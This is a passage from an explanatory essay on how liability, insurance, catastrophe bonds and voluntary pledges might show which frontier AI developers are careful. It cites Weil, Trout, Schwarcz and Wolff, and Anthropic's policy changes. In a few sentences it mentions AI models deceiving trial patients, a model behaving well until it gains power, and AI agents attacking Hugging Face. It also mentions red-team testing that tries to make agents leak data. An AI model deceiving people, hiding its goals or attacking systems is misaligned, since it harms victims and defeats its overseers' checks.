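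In Weil's example, the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If a court valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, *N* would be $80 billion, and ten equally injured patients would each receive $8 billion in punitive damages.

Anthropic could just about pay $80 billion. If the chance of extinction had been one in 100,000, the damages would be $800 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil's proposal extends the range of risks that liability can deter, but the damages for the largest risks would still exceed what developers could pay. The awards would also have to be larger if few dangerous systems caused a smaller accident before a catastrophic one. If only one in ten did, developers would on average pay a tenth of *N* unless courts multiplied the damages by ten.

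The idea could still improve a voluntary promise. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so a developer can put a meaningful amount at risk without having $1 trillion. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious near miss each year and a careless one has a 20% chance. A promise to pay $30 billion to a safety research fund after any near miss would cost the careful developer $0.6 billion a year on average and the careless one $6 billion. If the promise were worth $5 billion a year to each, only the careful developer would make it. Courts might refuse to enforce so large a penalty, so the developer might have to post the money as a bond. If the bond cost 5% a year to maintain, the average total cost would rise to $2.1 billion for the careful developer and $7.5 billion for the careless one, and the promise would still be worthwhile only for the careful developer.

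Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's plan:

- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.
- Smaller harms that reliably go with catastrophic risk may be hard to find.
- Courts would estimate the connection inconsistently and without much of the relevant information.
- Developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

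Weil suggests that tests of a model's abilities and tendencies could supply some of the estimates juries would need. Such tests might show whether a model can carry out a particular attack. But they are much less likely to establish whether its chance of causing extinction is one in a million or one in a thousand, and the damages would be a thousand times higher in the second case.

A developer might also learn to prevent the harms that serve as warnings without removing the underlying danger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts that this could happen, and proposes giving heavy weight to how closely each harm is related to the catastrophic risk. If a developer's models deceived patients in clinical trials, it would then save more money by training them not to deceive anyone than by merely keeping them out of trials. The proposal depends on juries being able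 to tell these two kinds of fix apart.

Some dangers may give no warning, and Weil acknowledges in work published by the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with these and with races between developers. A leading company's release may push its rivals to hurry, but making that company pay for the rivals' accidents would be neither feasible nor appropriate.

### Compulsory insurance

Firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's first example, full cover of $100,000 would be a poor bargain for someone with $30,000, because seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The careless developer in the trillion-dollar example has even less reason to insure, because full cover at a fair price would cost it $10 billion a year, while its expected loss without insurance is only $1 billion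 a year.

A law could require developers to carry this insurance. If each had to carry $500 billion of cover, and insurers could tell how careful each one was, the careful developer would pay $0.5 billion a year and the careless one $5 billion. The premiums would show which developer was careful. They would also give the careless developer a reason to improve, because a safer testing record would lower its premium. However, insurers might not be willing to sell that much cover.

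Compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if insurers can't observe how much care they take. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. Before the requirement, its own assets were at stake, so it might have paid for extra inspections and better training. Once insured, it has no reason to pay for them unless the insurer notices. Shavell's 2005 paper finds that a minimum asset requirement may work better in that case, though it can exclude firms whose work does more good than harm.

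Weil prefers compulsory insurance to the system in the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. He expects auditors who depend on developers for repeat business to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay claims if it is too lenient. It would also monitor the developer throughout the policy, and could reassess the premium after a major change, such as a new training run.

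But an insurer can become judgment-proof too. If it would fail after a $500 billion catastrophe, it has no financial reason to distinguish that from a $5 trillion one. Weil accepts that premiums wouldn't reflect the most extreme risks, and proposes that insurers publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. The public could learn more from those assessments than from the premiums. He also expects measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, to reduce the extreme risks. This is plausible for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but less so for a model that behaved well until it had the power to do otherwise.

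### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power faced many of these problems in the 1950s, when reactors had no accident record and a single accident could have bankrupted any operator. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranged payment for accidents in layers. Ordinary insurers cover the first layer, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million, the nuclear industry as a whole covers the next $13 billion or so, and the government stands behind the rest. The Paris Convention, an international agreement, also uses layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* lists them as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states together.

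Trout proposes similar rules for AI developers in a paper on catastrophic losses. After a catastrophe, or an event that could easily have become one, only the developer would be liable, whether or not it was at fault. Victims would know whom to sue and wouldn't have to prove negligence, though they would still have to show that the system caused the harm. The law would require the developer to buy insurance and would cap its liability. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay before going bankrupt, so it would protect them less than bankruptcy already does. Trout doubts, however, that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

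Under the industry's layer, the operators of all licensed American reactors must share the cost of an accident at any one of them. An article in Lawfare proposes the same arrangement for AI companies, to address three causes of underinvestment in safety: companies can't pay for the harm they cause, they compete to be first, and regulation lags behind the technology. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) also describes these causes.

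Sharing liability would make more money available to pay a judgment, but it wouldn't increase the amount a careless developer could lose. Suppose five developers with $100 billion each had to share the cost of a $1 trillion accident. Victims could collect $500 billion, but the developer that caused the accident would still lose only its own $100 billion. The larger effect would be on its rivals. If the careless developer had a 1% chance of causing such an accident each year, each rival would expect to lose $1 billion a year and would have a strong reason to find out what the careless developer was doing.

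Nuclear operators do watch one another. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practices. Operators must join it to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which its customers own. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. A similar body for AI could provide better evidence of care than a liability promise, because its inspectors would understand the technology and its members would share the losses. But the public would need to see its findings, and members might prefer to keep bad news private to protect their shared reputation.

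The government's layer has been the least informative, because its price depended so little on risk. The US government charged each nuclear plant a fee for its indemnity based on the plant's maximum power output. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* points out that an operator could reduce this fee only by building a smaller plant, so the fee gave it no reason to train its staff better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the government's terrorism insurance program also charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Some evidence suggests that this program has made insurers less careful. The industry's shared fund gradually replaced the nuclear indemnity, partly because of concern about the same effect.

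Both programs did persuade private companies to carry more of the risk than they otherwise would have. Governments also tend to rescue important industries and disaster victims even when they haven't promised to, so with a fee, companies at least pay for help they would probably receive anyway.

Trout proposes a government program for AI meant to set a better price. Developers would pay a fee before each large training run. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, to encourage honesty. Developers would still want to understate their own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when setting its fee.

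The fee would depend mainly on how much computing power went into training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If nothing else counted, a careful and a careless developer training models of the same size would pay the same, much as two nuclear plants with the same output paid the same fee. The fees would show which developer was careful only if the survey covered each company's safeguards and the government published the resulting fees.

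A developer can be charged a fee for a risk of extinction because it pays before anything happens, whereas compensation would come too late. The fee would work more like a tax than like insurance, since no government could pay out after such a disaster either. An insurer eventually learns from its claims if its prices are wrong, but the experts in Trout's survey could never check their estimates of extinction risk against the outcome.

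## The insurance AI developers can buy

Most companies that use AI already have some insurance against its mistakes, often without having asked for it. The companies that build the most advanced models also hold ordinary business policies, but can't buy enough cover to pay for a catastrophe. How much outsiders can learn from an AI company's insurance depends on what the policy covers and whether the insurer examined the AI before selling the policy.

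### Cover that nobody priced

If a chatbot gives bad advice or an agent deletes a customer's files, the company responsible may be able to claim on a policy written without AI in mind. Insurers call this silent cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes three types of policy that might pay when someone sues a developer. Technology errors and omissions insurance might cover a negligently built agent that gave wrong information or put a bug in a customer's code. General liability insurance might cover injuries caused by an agent inside a physical product. A few cyber policies might cover an agent that made a data breach worse. Courts tend to side with the policyholder where the wording is ambiguous.

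Sharkey and Abraham predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about whether insurers can cover AI will prove exaggerated, and that policies written for AI will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States.

Silent cover may well compensate victims, but it is almost no evidence of how careful a company is with AI. An insurer that didn't ask about AI can't have priced the risk from it. Large customers also usually require software suppliers to carry general liability and cyber policies, so careful and careless suppliers both have them.

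Insurers may be too relaxed about AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is large, although the surveys asked different people different questions and "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature".

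### Exclusions

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related losses from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for general liability policies that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' and officers' policies, which applies to any use of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that exclusions could discourage businesses from using the technology.

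Cyber insurance went through a similar stage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 led to claims on policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, and Lloyd's later told insurers to state whether their property policies covered such attacks. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a date for ending silent AI cover in the same way.

An exclusion that an insurer adds to every policy shows that the insurer is unsure about AI, not that any particular client is careless. The exclusion would be more informative if the insurer inspected each client and removed it only for those that passed.

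### Specialist policies

A small number of insurers and start-ups sell policies that expressly cover AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of which were products or endorsements that covered some AI losses. They found that sellers emphasized different risks:

| Seller | Main risks in its public materials |
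|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performing worse than promised, or getting worse over time |
| Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market | False statements by a model, and broader AI liability |
| Tokio Marine Kiln, CFC | Intellectual property claims and technology errors |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and cyberattacks that use AI |

These are marketing claims. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and they say they would have counted substantially fewer if they had required evidence from contracts.

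Munich Re has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. Suppose a software company promises a bank that its program will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and agrees to compensate the bank if it doesn't. Munich Re tests the program, sets a premium and reimburses the software company for any compensation it pays. This risk suits insurance because both sides can measure the failure rate over many payments. A company whose program catches 97% of fraud should pay a much lower premium than one whose program catches 95% only at its best.

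In April 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling AI liability insurance backed by Lloyd's insurers. Armilla first assesses the model, and the policy pays legal costs and damages if the model later performs worse than expected and someone sues. For example, the policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. But if the chatbot had been only 85% accurate when Armilla tested it, the same mistakes might not count as a failure. A customer judging an insured chatbot therefore needs to know how accurate it was when Armilla tested it.

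Testudo, another start-up, sells cover to businesses that use generative AI and face lawsuits over it. Its policies mainly cover the legal risk of using AI, so they may provide less evidence about the quality of the model.

### AIUC's audit

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with an audit. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An outside auditor checks a company's controls, and testers try to make its AI agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it shouldn't. A certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every three months. In 2025 AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million for losses caused by agents that had been through this process.

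Trout and colleagues suggest that an insurer could treat a passed audit as evidence of lower risk, or refuse to cover an AI agent without one. Insurers have used standards this way before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

Repeated tests suit AI better than a single inspection, because an agent may behave differently after an update. However, AIUC wrote the standard and also sells insurance to companies that meet it, so it has a reason to want many to pass. An insurer risking its own money would have some reason to be strict, but start-ups such as Armilla arrange policies for which other insurers mostly bear the losses. A start-up that approved bad risks would eventually lose the support of those insurers, but perhaps only after collecting several years of commissions.

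An audit of an agent also shows little about the model underneath it. A travel company might run its booking agent on one of OpenAI's models, add its own safeguards and pass an audit. The audit would be evidence that the agent rarely leaked passport numbers, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI had tested the model for its ability to attack power grids. Trout and colleagues even advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model's supplier.

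They give this advice because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Insurers normally rely on their clients having accidents at different times. If one faulty model cost 10,000 clients $1 million each on the same day, an insurer that covered them all would owe $10 billion. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but can't readily price a mistake that spreads from a model supplier to everyone who uses the model.

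### What frontier developers can buy

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 warns that the company's insurance may not be enough for the worst AI accidents. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an accident. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), insurers could also lack the expertise to cover the losses. More money from insurers would solve the capacity problem, but insurers that can't assess the risk still wouldn't know what to charge.

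*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance has already failed to fully cover a smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It also reports that the cost of Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance was rising. This increase is weak evidence about safety, because going public also exposes a company's directors to many more lawsuits.

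Less is known about OpenAI's insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and forming a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself.

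Frontier developers' ordinary insurance policies exclude many of the disasters people fear most. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit what the insurer will pay for any one error, however many people sue over it.

A company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial coverage, even by combining several policies. Anthropic has more than six times that in cash, according to Mowshowitz. A developer this rich could survive most accidents without insurance, and the available coverage would be too small to save it from the worst ones.

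### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurers might still make developers safer, and their prices might show which developers were careful. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when an insurer's inspections and requirements more than make up for the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout works for AIUC but did the research before joining the company.

Trout's answer depends first on how careful the firm was without insurance. If it already took the right amount of care, insurance can only make things worse. But he thinks frontier developers take too little care over rare catastrophes, because they are overconfident, may hope for a government rescue, and are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. He adds that each developer would pay the full cost of its own safety research, while competitors could copy the results.

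An insurer that covered all the AI developers would have better incentives in some respects. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who installs a fireproof roof also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for protecting them. A company that insures the whole street benefits from every house the roof saves. An insurer of five AI developers would benefit in the same way if a safety technique developed at one of them prevented accidents at the other four.

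Trout was surprised to find that developers' inability to pay was probably not the main problem. He concluded that Alphabet and Microsoft could easily survive a $20 billion liability, while several start-ups could not. Anthropic was a doubtful case then, but it has since built up enough cash to survive one. However, $20 billion is the most that insurers might cover, and AI might cause larger losses. If the loss were $1 trillion, every developer's limited assets would still be a problem.

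How much an insurer improves safety also depends on the insurance market. Trout expects the best results under these conditions:

- The insurer has a few large clients. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.
- The possible losses are catastrophic. An insurer can't learn the price of a catastrophe by selling cheap policies and waiting for claims, so it has to study the causes in advance.
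- The insurer specializes in the industry or is a mutual, like the one that nuclear operators own.
- It has little competition. Otherwise a rival could offer lower premiums to clients that the insurer had paid to make safer.
- The law makes developers pay whether or not they were negligent. If liability depends on negligence, the insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm.

Research on pollution insurance is consistent with the second condition. Some studies found that insurance against frequent, minor pollution made firms less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce accidents.

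Trout's verdict is that insurance could do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but that this is unlikely to happen without a law. Developers don't want enough of this cover, and insurers don't want to sell it. He gives approximate annual premiums as a share of the maximum payout:

| Type of cover | Annual premium | Cost of $100 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cyber insurance | 0.05% to 0.5% | $50,000 to $500,000 |
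| Typical technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $300,000 to $3 million |
| AI catastrophe, up to a few hundred million dollars | 6% to 10% | $6 million to $10 million |
| AI catastrophe, well above $500 million | Probably no sellers | |

The AI figures are estimates based on Trout's conversations with insurers, not prices developers have paid. Insurers also charge extra when they don't understand a risk, so a 10% premium doesn't mean they expect a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose they added five percentage points for this uncertainty, and correctly judged that a careful developer had a 1% chance of a total loss and a careless one had a 5% chance. The careful developer would pay 6% and the careless one 10%. Outsiders could still tell the two apart, but the careless developer would pay less than twice as much even though its risk was five times as high.

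Trout proposes requiring only the leading developers to buy insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover each and no exclusions for biological attacks or infrastructure failures. They could not use captives (their own insurance subsidiaries), and the insurer would need a strong credit rating. He hopes this would push developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). If they didn't, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

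Under such a law every leading developer would have insurance, so only the premium would be informative. In a mutual, each developer's rivals would also have a say in its premium, and it might reasonably hesitate to show them its worst test results.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that insurers are unlikely to charge AI companies according to how safe they are. They cite the history of cyber insurance, which many people once expected to make computer systems more secure.

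In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would use their claims records to find out which precautions worked, then give discounts to companies that took them. The discounts would encourage companies to improve their security, much as lower premiums encourage warehouse owners to install sprinklers.

Schwarcz and Wolff say that this mostly didn't happen. Many attacks went unreported, and attackers changed their methods as defenses improved, so past claims didn't predict new ones well. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised premiums sharply. Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten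 to turn it on for some old accounts.

Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose they charge $1,000 for every $1 million of revenue. A careful company with revenue of $500 million pays $500,000, and a careless one in the same industry with revenue of $50 million pays $50,000. Anyone who took a low premium as a sign of good security would think the careless company was more secure.

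Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Insurers have few records of AI accidents, the technology changes quickly, and even developers disagree about how to make it safe. Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed reports because victims' lawyers could use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the government itself should require testing, audits and incident reports.

Trout replies that insurers now scan many clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and that they have largely agreed on some precautions clients must take, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Such a requirement can improve security even if every client that meets it pays the same price. Trout also argues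 that AI systems are relatively cheap to test, since an insurer can attack a copy of an agent thousands of times without hurting anyone, which would be impossible with a nuclear reactor.

Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If a developer's premium rises with the number of customers its models serve, it has a reason to expand more slowly, even if the insurer ignores its safeguards. Such premiums might reduce total harm, but they wouldn't help anyone tell a careful developer from a careless one of the same size.

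Nuclear power is his best example of insurers pricing a rare catastrophe well. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years, and the insurers were much closer. But a reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, so an estimate of AI risk could be out of date before the policy expired.

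The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a market where many insurers compete for thousands of ordinary businesses, and it is a good guide to how insurers will treat companies that use AI. Trout's hopes depend on a market with one specialized insurer and a few very large clients, which doesn't yet exist for AI. Both sides think the government has to make companies disclose more. California took a step toward this in 2025 with a law that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law also limits financial penalties to $1 million.

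### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could take on some of the risk that insurers refuse. Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds as one way to cover the most extreme AI accidents. A company that wants protection sells bonds to investors, and a trustee holds the money in safe assets. If a defined event happens before the bonds mature, the investors lose some or all of the money. Otherwise they get it back, and in the meantime they earn more interest than they would on a safe bond. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used catastrophe bonds in 2020 to insure itself against earthquakes.

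The extra interest is a public price for the risk. Suppose a careful AI developer and a careless one each sell $100 million of one-year bonds, and investors lose everything if the issuer's models cause more than $1 billion of damage. If the chance of this is 1% for the careful developer and 5% for the careless one, investors expect to lose $1 million on the first bond and $5 million on the second, so they will want at least one and five percentage points of extra interest, respectively. If they also want three points for taking an unfamiliar risk, the bonds will pay four and eight points more than a safe bond.

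Anyone could compare these figures, whereas insurance premiums are usually secret. The bonds' price would also change as people traded them. If OpenAI had issued such bonds before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the change in their price afterwards would have shown how much more dangerous investors thought the company had become. Because the trustee already has the money, the payout doesn't depend on whether the investors can still pay.

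But the price would be only as accurate as investors' information. An insurer can ask for confidential test results before it sells a policy, while bond investors would mostly depend on what the developer chose to publish. They might judge the risk better if an independent firm inspected each developer and published its findings, as specialist firms do when they estimate hurricane risk for catastrophe bonds.

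The definition of the event also matters. If investors lose their money when any company's AI causes $1 billion of damage, the price reflects the risk from the whole industry and doesn't show which developer is careful. If the damage has to come from one developer's models, people may argue for years about the cause, whereas both sides can look up an earthquake's magnitude.

Investors may also demand much more interest for reasons unrelated to how careful a developer is. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely cause stock market crashes. An AI disaster might well cause one, since Trout and colleagues think that $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars in the worst case. Investors would want extra interest for the risk of losing money on their bonds and shares at once, so anyone who inferred the probability of a disaster from the interest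 rate would overestimate it.

The price of the bonds would leave out the risk of human extinction, because if humanity went extinct, investors would be no worse off for owning them. A promise of compensation leaves out this risk too.

After an accident, the investors' money could go to the victims instead of the developer, since a payout to the developer would give it less reason to prevent accidents. The developer would still pay the extra interest, which would be lower if investors trusted it.

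### What a certificate, a refusal or a captive reveals

A certificate of insurance is usually a one-page summary that names the insurer and lists the policy types, limits and dates. It typically doesn't list the exclusions, so a company can show a customer a valid general liability certificate even if the policy no longer covers AI. The customer would learn more by asking for the exclusions, the retention and the results of any test the insurer required.

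A policy that depends on an audit is better evidence. Suppose half of the companies selling AI agents are careful, and half of each group apply for insurance. If the audit passes 90% of careful applicants and 30% of careless ones, a company with the insurance has a 75% chance of being careful. A company without it still has a 39% chance, because many careful companies never applied. If the audit consisted of forms that any company could fill in, careful and careless applicants would pass equally often, and insured companies would be no more likely to be careful than uninsured ones.

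A refusal is hard to interpret while insurers refuse so many AI risks. If they won't sell any frontier developer $2 billion of catastrophe cover, the lack of it doesn't count against Anthropic in particular. A refusal would be more worrying if the insurer covered several developers and turned down only one. But outsiders would probably never hear about it, because the insurer has little reason to announce the refusal and the developer has even less.

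In *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (2026), Sellers reports that the cyber chief of the insurer Liberty called the warning in Anthropic's prospectus "a signal". It may be a useful signal to other insurers that their existing policies carry risks they haven't priced. But it is a poor signal of how careful Anthropic is, because companies have to warn investors about serious risks whether or not they are careful.

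A developer may insure itself for reasons other than confidence that its risk is low. Leland and Pyle's entrepreneur shows confidence by keeping a large share of a project because he could have sold that share instead. A frontier developer that can't buy catastrophe cover has to keep the risk, even if it thinks the risk is high. Where cover is available, a large company may still prefer a captive insurer because it is cheaper and lets the company keep its information private. Microsoft and Google both have captives, and Trout objects to captives because they aren't independent enough to restrain their owners.

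Regulators could get better evidence than customers can. They could ask several insurers to inspect every frontier developer and quote a price for the same $100 million of cover, with the same retention and exclusions. The quotes would be comparable, so regulators could ask a developer with much higher quotes than its rivals to explain the difference. But the insurers would have to be willing to sell at the prices they quoted, because otherwise they would have little reason to quote accurately.

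## Safety pledges compared with accepted liability

Frontier developers can buy little insurance against a catastrophe, and they have promised very little compensation to third parties. The public therefore judges them largely by their safety pledges. A developer can lose customers, staff or political goodwill if outsiders catch it breaking a pledge.

### The price of breaking a pledge

On average, a pledge costs the developer that makes it

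chance of breaking it × chance that outsiders find out × penalty if they do

Suppose two developers pledge to finish a set of safety tests before every release. The careful one has a 5% chance of breaking the pledge in a given year and the careless one has a 50% chance. If outsiders notice one breach in five, and each noticed breach costs $500 million in lost business, the pledge costs the careful developer $5 million a year on average and the careless one $50 million. If being thought careful is worth $1 billion a year, both will make the pledge.

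The penalty would have to be $10 billion to deter the careless developer, or $2 billion if outsiders noticed every breach. Vague wording makes breaches harder to detect, since nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to act "responsibly". A right to revise the pledge also helps a careless developer, which can change the text before breaching it.

Outsiders may also learn little about a company from a sincere pledge. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that ethical principles can be useless as signals of how a company will behave, since the company may not do what the people who wrote them intended.

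### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could and couldn't do, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model. The White House didn't set up a system to check whether the companies kept them.

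In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

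All 16 companies had made the same promises, so no one could have used the promises to predict which companies would score well. The scores are also an imperfect measure of compliance. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of it. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company with good security might have kept the details secret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

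It is also unclear how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly overlapping group of 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. These would explain how a company assesses risks and, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, set thresholds at which it would act to reduce them. The companies also promised to hold back a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether it should have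 held back a model, because each company chooses its own thresholds and runs many of the tests itself.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay a release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause or delay unilaterally.

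Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes an exception that was already in the old policy. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under the new policy, Anthropic is willing to reach that level first.

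The policy had always said that Anthropic could revise it, so the company could drop the promise without formally breaking it. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that Anthropic benefited from this belief because it made working there more socially acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he prefers an open announcement to a quiet breach later. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

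Anthropic suffered no obvious commercial penalty for not keeping the promise. Nine months later it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though it might have raised more if it had kept the promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, defends it by arguing that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding rules wisely. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, and that the new policy gave outsiders more information they could verify.

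Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a similar difficulty with promises between governments the type shift problem. A government may make a promise sincerely, but its leaders can change their minds or be replaced. An enforceable contract to pay for harm has an advantage over a promise because it would bind a company's later managers even if they disagreed with it.

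### What pledges can still achieve

Pledges can influence rivals even if they don't prove that a company is careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Amodei has an interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible because AI researchers are scarce. Employees can also see breaches that outsiders would miss, and a written pledge gives them something specific to hold managers to.

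People who spoke to Transformer defended the White House commitments as a good first step, saying they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also bans materially false statements about whether they are following their framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

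In the testing example, a $1 million fine on top of the $500 million of lost business would cost the careless developer only another $100,000 a year on average. The law may do more by making breaches easier to detect, since it requires developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. If outsiders noticed half of all breaches instead of a fifth, the pledge would cost the careless developer about $125 million a year and the careful one about $12.5 million. The careless developer's cost would still be far too low to stop it from making the pledge.

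A careless developer can also write an undemanding framework. SB 53 lets each company decide most of what it promises, and revise those promises later if it publishes its reasons. Heavier fines could encourage vaguer promises, but the wording would then be informative, because a promise to complete ten named tests before release is riskier for a careless developer than a promise to "consider appropriate testing". The buyers in Grossman's model would assume the worst about anything a framework left vague.

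### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer can also sacrifice something up front, such as time. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions. No safety incident had prompted the delay, he said, and the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

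The announcement contained something like each of the four kinds of costly signal that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied to AI in their 2023 brief for CSET:

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Six weeks of lost time |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help improve its successors |
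| Reducible | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | Work on security and alignment that could prevent a later theft or accident |
| Tying hands | Only if it backs down | A public promise to extend the delay if necessary |

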